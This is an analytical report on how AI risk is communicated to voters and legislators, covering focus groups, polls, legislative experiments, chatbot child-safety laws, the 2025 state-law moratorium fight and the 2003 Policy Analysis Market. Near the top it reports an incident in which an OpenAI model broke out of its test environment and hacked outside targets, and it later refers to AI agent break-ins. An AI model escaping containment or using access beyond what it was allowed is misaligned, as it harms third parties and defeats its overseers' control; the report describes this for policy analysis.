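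The first-round script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made dangers that had sounded like conjecture seem plausible to conservatives as well.

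Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the comparison between rounds is not an experiment. The scripts also differed in more than their examples. The second acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and it replaced the unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious describes the effect without giving scores, so readers can't judge its size.

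In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The incident made people believe in a danger, but they did not need that belief to accept the rules, which may matter more to anyone trying to pass a bill. Conservatives were also more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation", a phrase that made them think of bureaucracy.

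### The case for stating extinction risk plainly

People who fear that AI could cause extinction but talk only about jobs may win support for laws that don't reduce that risk. A voter worried about unemployment will reasonably ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which makes a powerful model easier to shut down. Listeners may also feel misled and lose trust in the speaker when they learn what the speaker was really worried about. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour starting with everyday harms, concede that these campaigns could stall at symbolic measures such as parental controls for chatbots.

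Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a plain statement can persuade newcomers. On March 11, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put common questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys taken before and after the event for the 89 of about 180 attendees whose answers could be matched. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the change depended heavily on how much people already knew about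 the arguments.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the newcomers lowered their estimates, though they should have resisted a talk with that title if people recoil from reminders of death. But everyone in the room had chosen to come, so the study missed the people Trippenbach and colleagues worry about, who would see the title and stay at home. The attendees' average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%. The study also had no comparison group, attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares,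 and he was an author of the study.

Shorter messages have also had some success. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, people read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much an article has changed them, so these figures are probably too high. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people, found that media coverage could raise awareness of the risk and that most people whose awareness increased wanted government involved in regulating AI.

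The better evidence for speaking plainly about catastrophe is older and comes from randomised experiments. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made people take the danger more seriously, and Johanna's articles, which openly described a possible catastrophe, all increased support for a regulator. These studies show that a plain statement about extinction can persuade people, but not that it is the best choice, because none of them compared it with an equally long message about jobs or children.

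### Belief without priority

Voters can believe that AI may end humanity without treating it as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of those polled, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

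By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. The other 4% who ranked it there did not think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres. The figures are approximate because of rounding, and the groups are small, at roughly 60 and 120 people. Still, persuading more people that AI could end humanity would probably not produce many voters who punish a politician for ignoring it. Some of the 27% may also not have meant their answer very seriously, since telling a pollster that extinction is likely has no consequences for them.

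Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Far more people will say they are concerned about something, or see a moderate risk of it, than will call it likely, so these polls don't show that belief in extinction had more than doubled since June.

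Asking the same poll question repeatedly is a better way to measure change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives.

That is hard to reconcile with the focus groups, in which a real incident won conservatives over. Perhaps most conservatives, like most of Engagious' participants, hadn't heard of the incident. Those who had may have heard about it from commentators who played it down, whereas the focus groups heard about it in a script that had already discussed jobs and harm to children. Or the effect on the focus groups may have faded after the sessions.

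The parties also differ on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called them very serious. They differ much less on what to do. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions. Given a choice between no regulation and mandatory standards to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, voters chose the standards by 78% to 8%.

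The AI Policy Institute favours AI oversight as well as polling on it. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) states that the institute's purpose is to educate policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks, and that it has a sister organisation for advocacy. Its results show that support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the June poll, 57% supported a ban on a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was to build it with safeguards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, so majority support seems secure, though its size varies with the wording.

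Most people favor milder measures than the most alarming scenarios seem to require. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled. Advocates can apparently name the danger openly and keep most voters' support if they propose conditions that developers must meet rather than a permanent ban.

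Whether any of this wins votes is less certain. Toscano and Stone told each participant about a candidate for Congress with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made the participant more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. But they advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt", since people who say they would switch their vote often don't. The only other positions they tested were limits on state AI laws and faster permits for data centres' power supply, so the experiment can't show how a candidate who campaigned on the risk of extinction would fare.

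### Why the results differ

An extinction message can finish last in a ranking and still persuade people. If, for example, 60% of voters support a testing law, an extinction message might raise support to 65% and a jobs message to 68%. A MaxDiff test would then rank extinction below jobs, while a randomised experiment would show that both messages work. So Seismic's result and Johanna's are compatible, and an advocate with time for only one message would have reason to choose jobs.

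The length of the message probably matters too. People know how someone loses a job, so a single sentence is enough to bring the danger to mind. Few people can work out the steps by which an AI system would escape control, and one sentence is too short to explain them. Johanna's participants read a whole article, and the Harvard audience listened for about an hour. The short format of Seismic's test may therefore have put extinction at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have in a hearing or a long interview. Social media posts and campaign leaflets, however, are much closer to Seismic's format.

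The published results also cover different steps towards political action. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and policies too, but their article reports only the results on beliefs about AI. Johanna also reports support for policies. Seismic asked people to predict what would make them act, and such predictions may be wrong. In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that scored highest for mobilising people may therefore lead many of them to retrain rather than take political action.

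Several of the researchers have a stake in the results. Seismic argues for a movement built on everyday harms, Soares promotes a book about extinction, and the Institute for Family Studies opposes preemption. That doesn't mean they misreported their numbers, but they chose the messages, scenarios and alternatives, and the data-centre question shows how much such choices can change a result. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data, so their findings are the easiest of these to check.

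Finally, Seismic ran its test in October 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues argued at the time that an AI takeover had no precedent in human experience, so people had nothing to relate it to. The break-ins are at least a partial precedent, and the focus groups of August 2026 suggest that hearing about a break-in can make the larger danger believable. Jobs and children might still score higher than existential risk if Seismic repeated its test now, but the low score for existential risk is the result most likely to change.

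## What moves legislators: stories, expertise and named victims

Legislators hear more appeals than voters do, rely on staff to filter them, and leave a public record of what they supported. A story that persuades survey respondents may therefore not persuade legislators. A few researchers have run experiments on legislators, mostly at the state level, where there are thousands of them.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

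In late 2021, Daniel Schiff, who also ran the study of Twitter messages, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six randomly chosen emails with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

Each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails put economic and international competition first, and others put ethical and social effects first. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China, so a "story"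 here didn't have to be about an individual.

An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, for example, the rate would have been 64 per 1,000 with expert information and 67 per 1,000 with stories.

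Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work at least as well as expertise, even on a subject as technical as AI. Both did equally well regardless of the legislator's party. Legislatures engaged more if they had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information were also less likely to respond to an offer of it.

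The finding that stories and expertise performed about equally well is more convincing than the finding that each outperformed the control. Control offices could click only on a link to an organisation's website, which is less interesting than a fact sheet or a story about a wrongful arrest, so some of the extra clicks in the other groups may reflect curiosity about the link. The person who clicked may also have been an aide, or an opponent of regulation who wanted to know what the other side was saying. A click shows that someone paid brief attention to the email, but it doesn't show whether the legislator later sponsored a bill, changed a position or voted differently.

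### Who delivers the expertise

In other experiments, which measured what legislators do in public, expertise from lobbyists had little effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. All the bills and budget items were real, and the lobbyists wanted them to pass.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who was well known in a Southern legislature met members in their offices and briefed them on veterans' bills. A legislative staffer for the Veterans' Caucus gave other members the same information. The researchers randomly chose who would brief each legislator and on which four of 16 bills, then counted how many legislators cosponsored each bill.

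The veteran's briefings made no detectable difference. The staffer's briefings raised support by more than 10 percentage points in the raw figures, but by chance they had included two already popular bills unusually often. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 4 points.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a Northern state and asked them to post on Twitter in support of education funding. In two of these, legislators who also received a research report were no more likely to post than those who received only the request. In the last, the control group heard nothing from the lobbyist, and no legislator in either group posted.

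An earlier experiment in the Southern legislature, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), found that a staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%, or about five percentage points. The briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but did not persuade the rest. One briefing criticised a flaw in a bill's drafting, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is rare experimental evidence that information can change a vote.

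Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their aides, but only when they met over dinner. An AI safety group with a technical case may therefore do better to convince a committee's nonpartisan staff than to send members another report.

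The lobbyists in these experiments approached legislators after the bills were largely written. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more when legislators are still choosing subjects and drafting text, so the experiments don't show that lobbying is useless. The emails about AI went out at that earlier stage, which may partly explain why they got a response.

Stories can also fail with legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports a late 2019 survey of 623 state legislators about public spending on childcare. Some read about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two children. Others read the same arguments without the couple, a combination of the two, or nothing.

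None of the messages increased support for the policies. Legislators who read the story were less willing to act on the policies than those who read nothing, for instance by discussing them with colleagues or introducing them for debate. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale and barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Among Republicans, the story also weakened the belief that childcare was a good investment. Yet the same story had increased support among the general public that autumn.

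Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had already debated childcare and had records to defend. Liberal legislators' support was also already so high that it had little room to rise. In 2021, by contrast, few statehouses had debated AI. The difference matches the experiments on the public, in which a vivid case changed views on satellite security more than views on science funding, where opinions were firmer.

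### Two families and the chatbot laws

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him.

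The parents took their accounts to legislators in person. Garcia supported California's SB 243, which state Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025. On September 16, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Six weeks later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

California's legislature passed two bills on chatbots and children that September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other in October. The one he signed, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suidical thoughts. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The other bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies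 from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers. Newsom said it might amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools. Of the three bills, only SB 243 became law in 2025.

Adam Raine was alive when Padilla introduced SB 243, so his death can't have prompted the bill, though his parents' lawsuit may have helped it through its final votes. Setzer's death and Garcia's lawsuit came before the bill, and its duty to respond to suicidal thoughts fits what Garcia alleged.

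The veto shows that the deaths did not settle how strict the law should be, even though both California bills rested on the same kind of harm and the governor expressed sympathy with the aim of both. Opponents could accept that a chatbot had harmed a child and still argue that a remedy would deprive other children of something useful.

Donation experiments give little reason to think that a named victim moves people more than a statistic does. But a bereaved parent, unlike a name in a fundraising letter, can answer a senator's questions, sue, and return for the next hearing. A legislator who opposes a bill the parent supports may also have to explain why to the parent in public. This probably accounts for some of bereaved families' influence, although no experiment has isolated the effect.

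### The 99–1 vote

Garcia also took part in the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. In spring 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in competing with China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

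The Senate was considering the bill under budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but largely excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. To make the moratorium qualify, Cruz turned it into a condition for federal broadband money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned states that regulating AI could lose them access to the whole $42 billion broadband program, not only the $500 million in new money. This gave state governments a financial reason to object as well as a constitutional one. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

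Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican opponent in the Senate. With the backing of Nashville's music industry, her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and voices. An exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

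Advocates attacked that condition within hours. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statements. A coalition of more than 130 organisations pointed out that many of these laws "burden AI systems by design" because states wrote them specifically to deal with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the moratorium could still override even the ELVIS Act.

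On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, on an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1.

The margin greatly overstates how many senators the examples had convinced. Republicans held 53 seats. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, the amendment would fail on a 50–50 tie with three Republican votes and pass with four. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes a reporter who, after Blackburn withdrew, counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, so Cruz could not lose another. More Republicans then turned against it, and once defeat was certain, the rest had little reason to go on record for an unpopular provision. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the wider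 budget bill.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn, the most important of the first few Republicans to oppose the moratorium, seems to have cared more about the people the state laws protected than about states' rights as a principle. On the Senate floor she praised states for "protecting children in the virtual space" and for protecting entertainers. Her written statement, in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), shows that she did not object to preemption as such, but wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy first, which would then override state laws.

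Self-interest could also explain these facts. Musicians are a powerful constituency in Tennessee, and in August the senator announced a run for governor there. The example of the copied musician helped opponents partly because she had a home industry and an existing state law to defend.

Garcia's influence is harder to measure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter she wrote the week before the vote, which said the moratorium would give companies "free rein" to release products that encourage suicide. A group of parents whose children had died after online harms made the same appeal. Cruz's offer to exempt child-safety laws is better evidence that such cases influenced senators, since he would not have needed to make it if child safety swayed no votes.

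Other Republicans gave a wider range of reasons. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), jobs and states' rights. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies and urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to phone their senators. According to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Davis also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

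Trump's position may have mattered as much as any example. Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "terrific", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium in public. Republicans could therefore vote against the moratorium without defying him.

The order of events suggests that the collapse of the deal was the immediate cause of the defeat, and that the states' opposition made it safe for other Republicans to follow Blackburn. The governors and attorneys general had already objected by that Sunday, but the moratorium was still under consideration. Cruz claimed that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to the deal, which is self-serving but plausible given the vote count.

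The examples mattered most in the argument over the exemptions. Few people would campaign against the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden." Opponents instead asked whether Tennessee could still protect a singer's voice or a child, and Blackburn could not be sure that it could. An example can evidently help defeat a clause by giving people a specific case to test it on.

Stopping the moratorium was also easier than passing a law. Blackburn's side needed to win one vote in one chamber, while a federal law to protect the same musicians has to clear every stage of the legislative process. The NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee only in June 2026. S&P Global reported that Cruz and two other Republicans raised free-speech concerns about it, and that the House version was still waiting in committee.

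### When a story works on only one party

Protecting children and musicians is not a partisan cause, which helped Blackburn and Cantwell work together. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how AI policy becomes partisan. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and on the history of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

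About 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties differed over particular uses of AI and over how government should respond.

| Share of legislators who... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| See more risk than benefit in personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
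| See more risk than benefit in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| See more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| See more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |

Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, and only about 43 of them were Democrats, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the gaps on police and weapons are too large to dismiss as chance. They suggest that the story of Robert Williams, which helped win clicks from both parties, would have divided the parties if it had come with a bill to restrict police use of facial recognition.

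The same problem arose in state debates. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. One opponent called the bill a "solution in search of a problem." The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped the bill's requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

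A concrete example also helped the Idaho bill. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and legislators who had opposed the bill took an interest. The example shifted the discussion from criminal justice, where the parties already had positions, to the state's own use of computers. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously, but the example was not the only reason. The bail industry had also lobbied hard for the bill because the software threatened its business.

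Illinois legislators disagreed more about the remedy than about the subject. A 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race, even though the amendment had no means of enforcement. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the companies that use AI did not unite against it as insurers had against the 2021 bill.

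Jacobson and colleagues identify four factors that can make AI a partisan issue: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who campaigns for it, and which older policy dispute it becomes part of. They studied only laws that passed, so they can't say how often these factors stopped a bill. But the pattern suggests that a story keeps appealing to both parties as long as it points to a new problem and a modest duty, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. The same story can lose one party's support when its teller links it to race or policing, or asks for a new regulator.

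The survey also predates ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the opportunity for bipartisan laws has since narrowed, as developers have organised their lobbying and proposals have moved from disclosure to stronger controls. If an advocate emailed the same 7,300 offices today, Republicans and Democrats might no longer click on the same stories.

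## Programs damaged by their own examples: the Policy Analysis Market and grey goo

A proposal's supporters sometimes publish the example that opponents later use against it. Two senators got the Policy Analysis Market cancelled in July 2003 by citing sample bets from its own website. Supporters of molecular manufacturing, a plan to build products by positioning individual molecules, say something similar happened to them. Its best-known advocate, K. Eric Drexler, had warned that self-copying machines might consume all life and turn it into "grey goo". The examples damaged both programs, but less than their supporters came to believe.

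### What the market would have traded

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the candidate a 40% chance should buy at any price below 40 cents and sell at any price above it. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange that has covered presidential elections since 1988, consistently beat the polls.

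DARPA, the Pentagon agency that pays for speculative research, began funding work on such markets in 2001. One of its contractors was Net Exchange, a small San Diego company whose team included Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Hanson describes a plan to cover eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter of the year, traders would predict military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. They would also predict a few totals, including world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism.

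The unusual part of the design was that traders could bet on combinations of events. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the market's website, drawn up before the Iraq war. Each of four contracts pays $1 if its combination of events occurs:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime falls within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy is overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 |
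| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 |

The four prices add up to $1 because exactly one combination must occur. Traders give the Iraqi regime a 50% chance of surviving the month (0.30 + 0.20). The chance of an overthrow in Jordan is 60% if the regime survives (0.30 / 0.50) and 10% if it doesn't (0.05 / 0.50). An analyst could use such prices to estimate how instability in one country relates to instability in another, or what might happen if the US withdrew its troops from Saudi Arabia, which was the kind of question Hanson most wanted to ask.

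Nobody had shown that the market would work. In an early simulation, a dozen students traded for real money over several days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". A later laboratory version did better. It had an automated trader that always offered to buy or sell, with a subsidy to cover its losses. The first public test was to give 100 people $100 each to trade.

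The website also had a sample screen, which Hanson describes as faint background. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had put some colourful examples on it, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat, then the Palestinian leader, and a missile attack by North Korea, a country the market did not cover. The Associated Press's *Pentagon Abandons Terrorism Betting Plan* also lists the overthrow of King Abdullah II of Jordan.

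Looney notes that assassinations were not officially listed as a likely market. But the plan left room for contracts on specific events as situations arose. *Pentagon kills 'terror futures market'* (Schoen, 2003) reports that the possible contracts included questions about Arafat's assassination. The sample bets were unrepresentative of the program, but the senators did not make them up.

### From the press conference to the cancellation

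Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, both Democrats, held their press conference on the morning of Monday, July 28, 2003. The market was due to open registration that Friday. The Washington Times (2003) reported that they also wrote to John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose DARPA office oversaw the program, to demand that he end it at once. They objected that anyone, including a terrorist, could bet anonymously on a future attack and profit from it.

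Dorgan repeated the charge on the Senate floor later that day. According to the Congressional Record's *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), he said that a person he had told about the market refused to believe it, and that he had at first thought it was a spoof from *The Onion*. He invited listeners to look at the website. This was effective because anyone who suspected the senators of exaggerating could find Arafat's name on a site the Pentagon had paid for.

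News of the market spread quickly. The blog post *Now I've seen everything* (2003) includes a news item from 3:20 that afternoon that already mentions Arafat and the North Korean missiles. ABC covered the story on its evening news. Wolf (2003), in *DARPA's FutureMAP*, recalls seeing a ten-second clip of Wyden attacking a "terrorism lottery" and says the newscasters did not explain what he was talking about. In ten seconds, a newscaster can report that the Pentagon will take bets on an assassination but can't explain what a conditional probability is.

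DARPA responded on Monday but did little to correct the impression. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003), the agency said it was exploring ways to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks" and that markets were often better than experts. It also volunteered two doubts, including whether adversaries could manipulate the prices. Polk told Schoen the same day, "This isn't really a terrorism market," but DARPA, whose word would have counted for more, had just described it as a tool against terrorism.

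Someone then took the sample screen off the website, which made matters worse. On Tuesday morning Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, asked the party's Senate leader, Tom Daschle, whether the items had been "on the Web site yesterday and removed today", and Daschle confirmed that they had. *Trading in Death* (2003), in the Congressional Record, includes the exchange and Daschle's description of two charts of the website. Daschle read out sample prices, including 23 cents for the overthrow of Jordan's king, and asked how long it would be before traders tried to bring about the events they had bet on.

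By then the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told senators that he had learned of the program from a newspaper on his way to their hearing. "I share your shock," he said, and added that the Pentagon was ending the program. At another hearing, John Warner, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, announced that he had just telephoned DARPA's director and they had agreed to stop it. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a list of news reports, includes a Dow Jones headline about Warner's announcement, timed at 15:26 GMT (11:26 a.m. in Washington), twenty hours after the news item of Monday afternoon.

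After Democrats attacked the market, senior Republicans quickly abandoned it. The Washington Times reported that Pat Roberts, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called it "absurd". Meirowitz and Tucker note that newspapers denounced the market on July 29 as "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". Dorgan and Wyden had used those words the day before, which means much of the press was repeating the market's opponents. According to Hanson, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offending contracts.

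The cancellation covered all of FutureMAP, DARPA's wider program on prediction markets. Half a dozen other research teams, which had just won $100,000 each, lost their projects. So did Neoteric Technologies, a contractor that had demonstrated a market on SARS.

### Did informed journalists like the market better?

Hanson later tried to measure whether the journalists who knew most about the market thought better of it. As Econlib (2005) describes the study, independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Hanson had no direct measure of what each journalist knew, so he used six signs of it:

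- whether the piece mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge of the project
- how long after the initial outcry it appeared
- how long it was
- whether it was news or opinion
- how prestigious the publication was
- how often the publication came out, on the assumption that a monthly has more time for research than a daily

All six signs were associated with more favourable coverage. Hanson also combined them in a multiple regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *terrorism futures*, the model predicts a "solidly favorable" impression from a 2,000-word news article that mentions an insider and appears in a prestigious monthly a hundred days later. These conditions are unusually favourable, and hardly any article meets them. The typical reader in July 2003 saw a much shorter and more hostile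 article.

Econlib's writer thinks the natural interpretation is that the more journalists knew about the market, the more they liked it, but there are others. Most people with firsthand knowledge had built the market and naturally defended it. Writers who return to a dead program three months later are also likely to be those who think its critics were wrong. A reader of Econlib's article suggested that the delay occurred because people need time to think of a rationale for a bad idea. Another reason for caution is that Hanson had designed much of the market, though he used outside raters.

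Some well-informed people opposed the market within days. The Nobel prize-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote in *Terrorism* (2003) that the proposal took the Bush administration's "naive belief in free-market economics" to a new level of absurdity. The Yale economist Robert Shiller said the market might provide signals about the next attack but was "morally repugnant", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism* (2003).

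The study offers stronger evidence about timing than about who was right. Coverage became friendlier over time, but the Pentagon had made its decision in a day. Even if Hanson is right about what better-informed journalists thought, most of their coverage came too late to save the program.

### Other reasons the market fell

Hanson told Nextgov that "unfortunate examples used on the Web site" had killed the Policy Analysis Market (*DOD's misguided bet on the future*). But the market had other weaknesses that might have ended it anyway.

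The market's most obvious liability was Poindexter. As President Reagan's national security adviser, he had been at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted the money to rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress, though an appeals court overturned the verdict. Editorials attacked him by name as often as they attacked the market, and Durbin mentioned his past on the Senate floor. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a contract on whether Poindexter would resign. Early trading suggested a 40% chance that he would be gone by the end of August, and he resigned that month. Yet the research predated his arrival at DARPA, and Hanson had never met him.

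Poindexter's office also ran Total Information Awareness (TIA), a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. Senator Ron Wyden was its leading critic in Congress. The Senate had already voted to cut off money for the whole office, including FutureMAP, but the House had not. In his office's release celebrating the market's cancellation, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Wyden called it "another step toward shutting down the entire TIA program". Congress closed the office that September. Without the sample bets, the market would probably have lasted only about two months longer, unless DARPA had moved it elsewhere.

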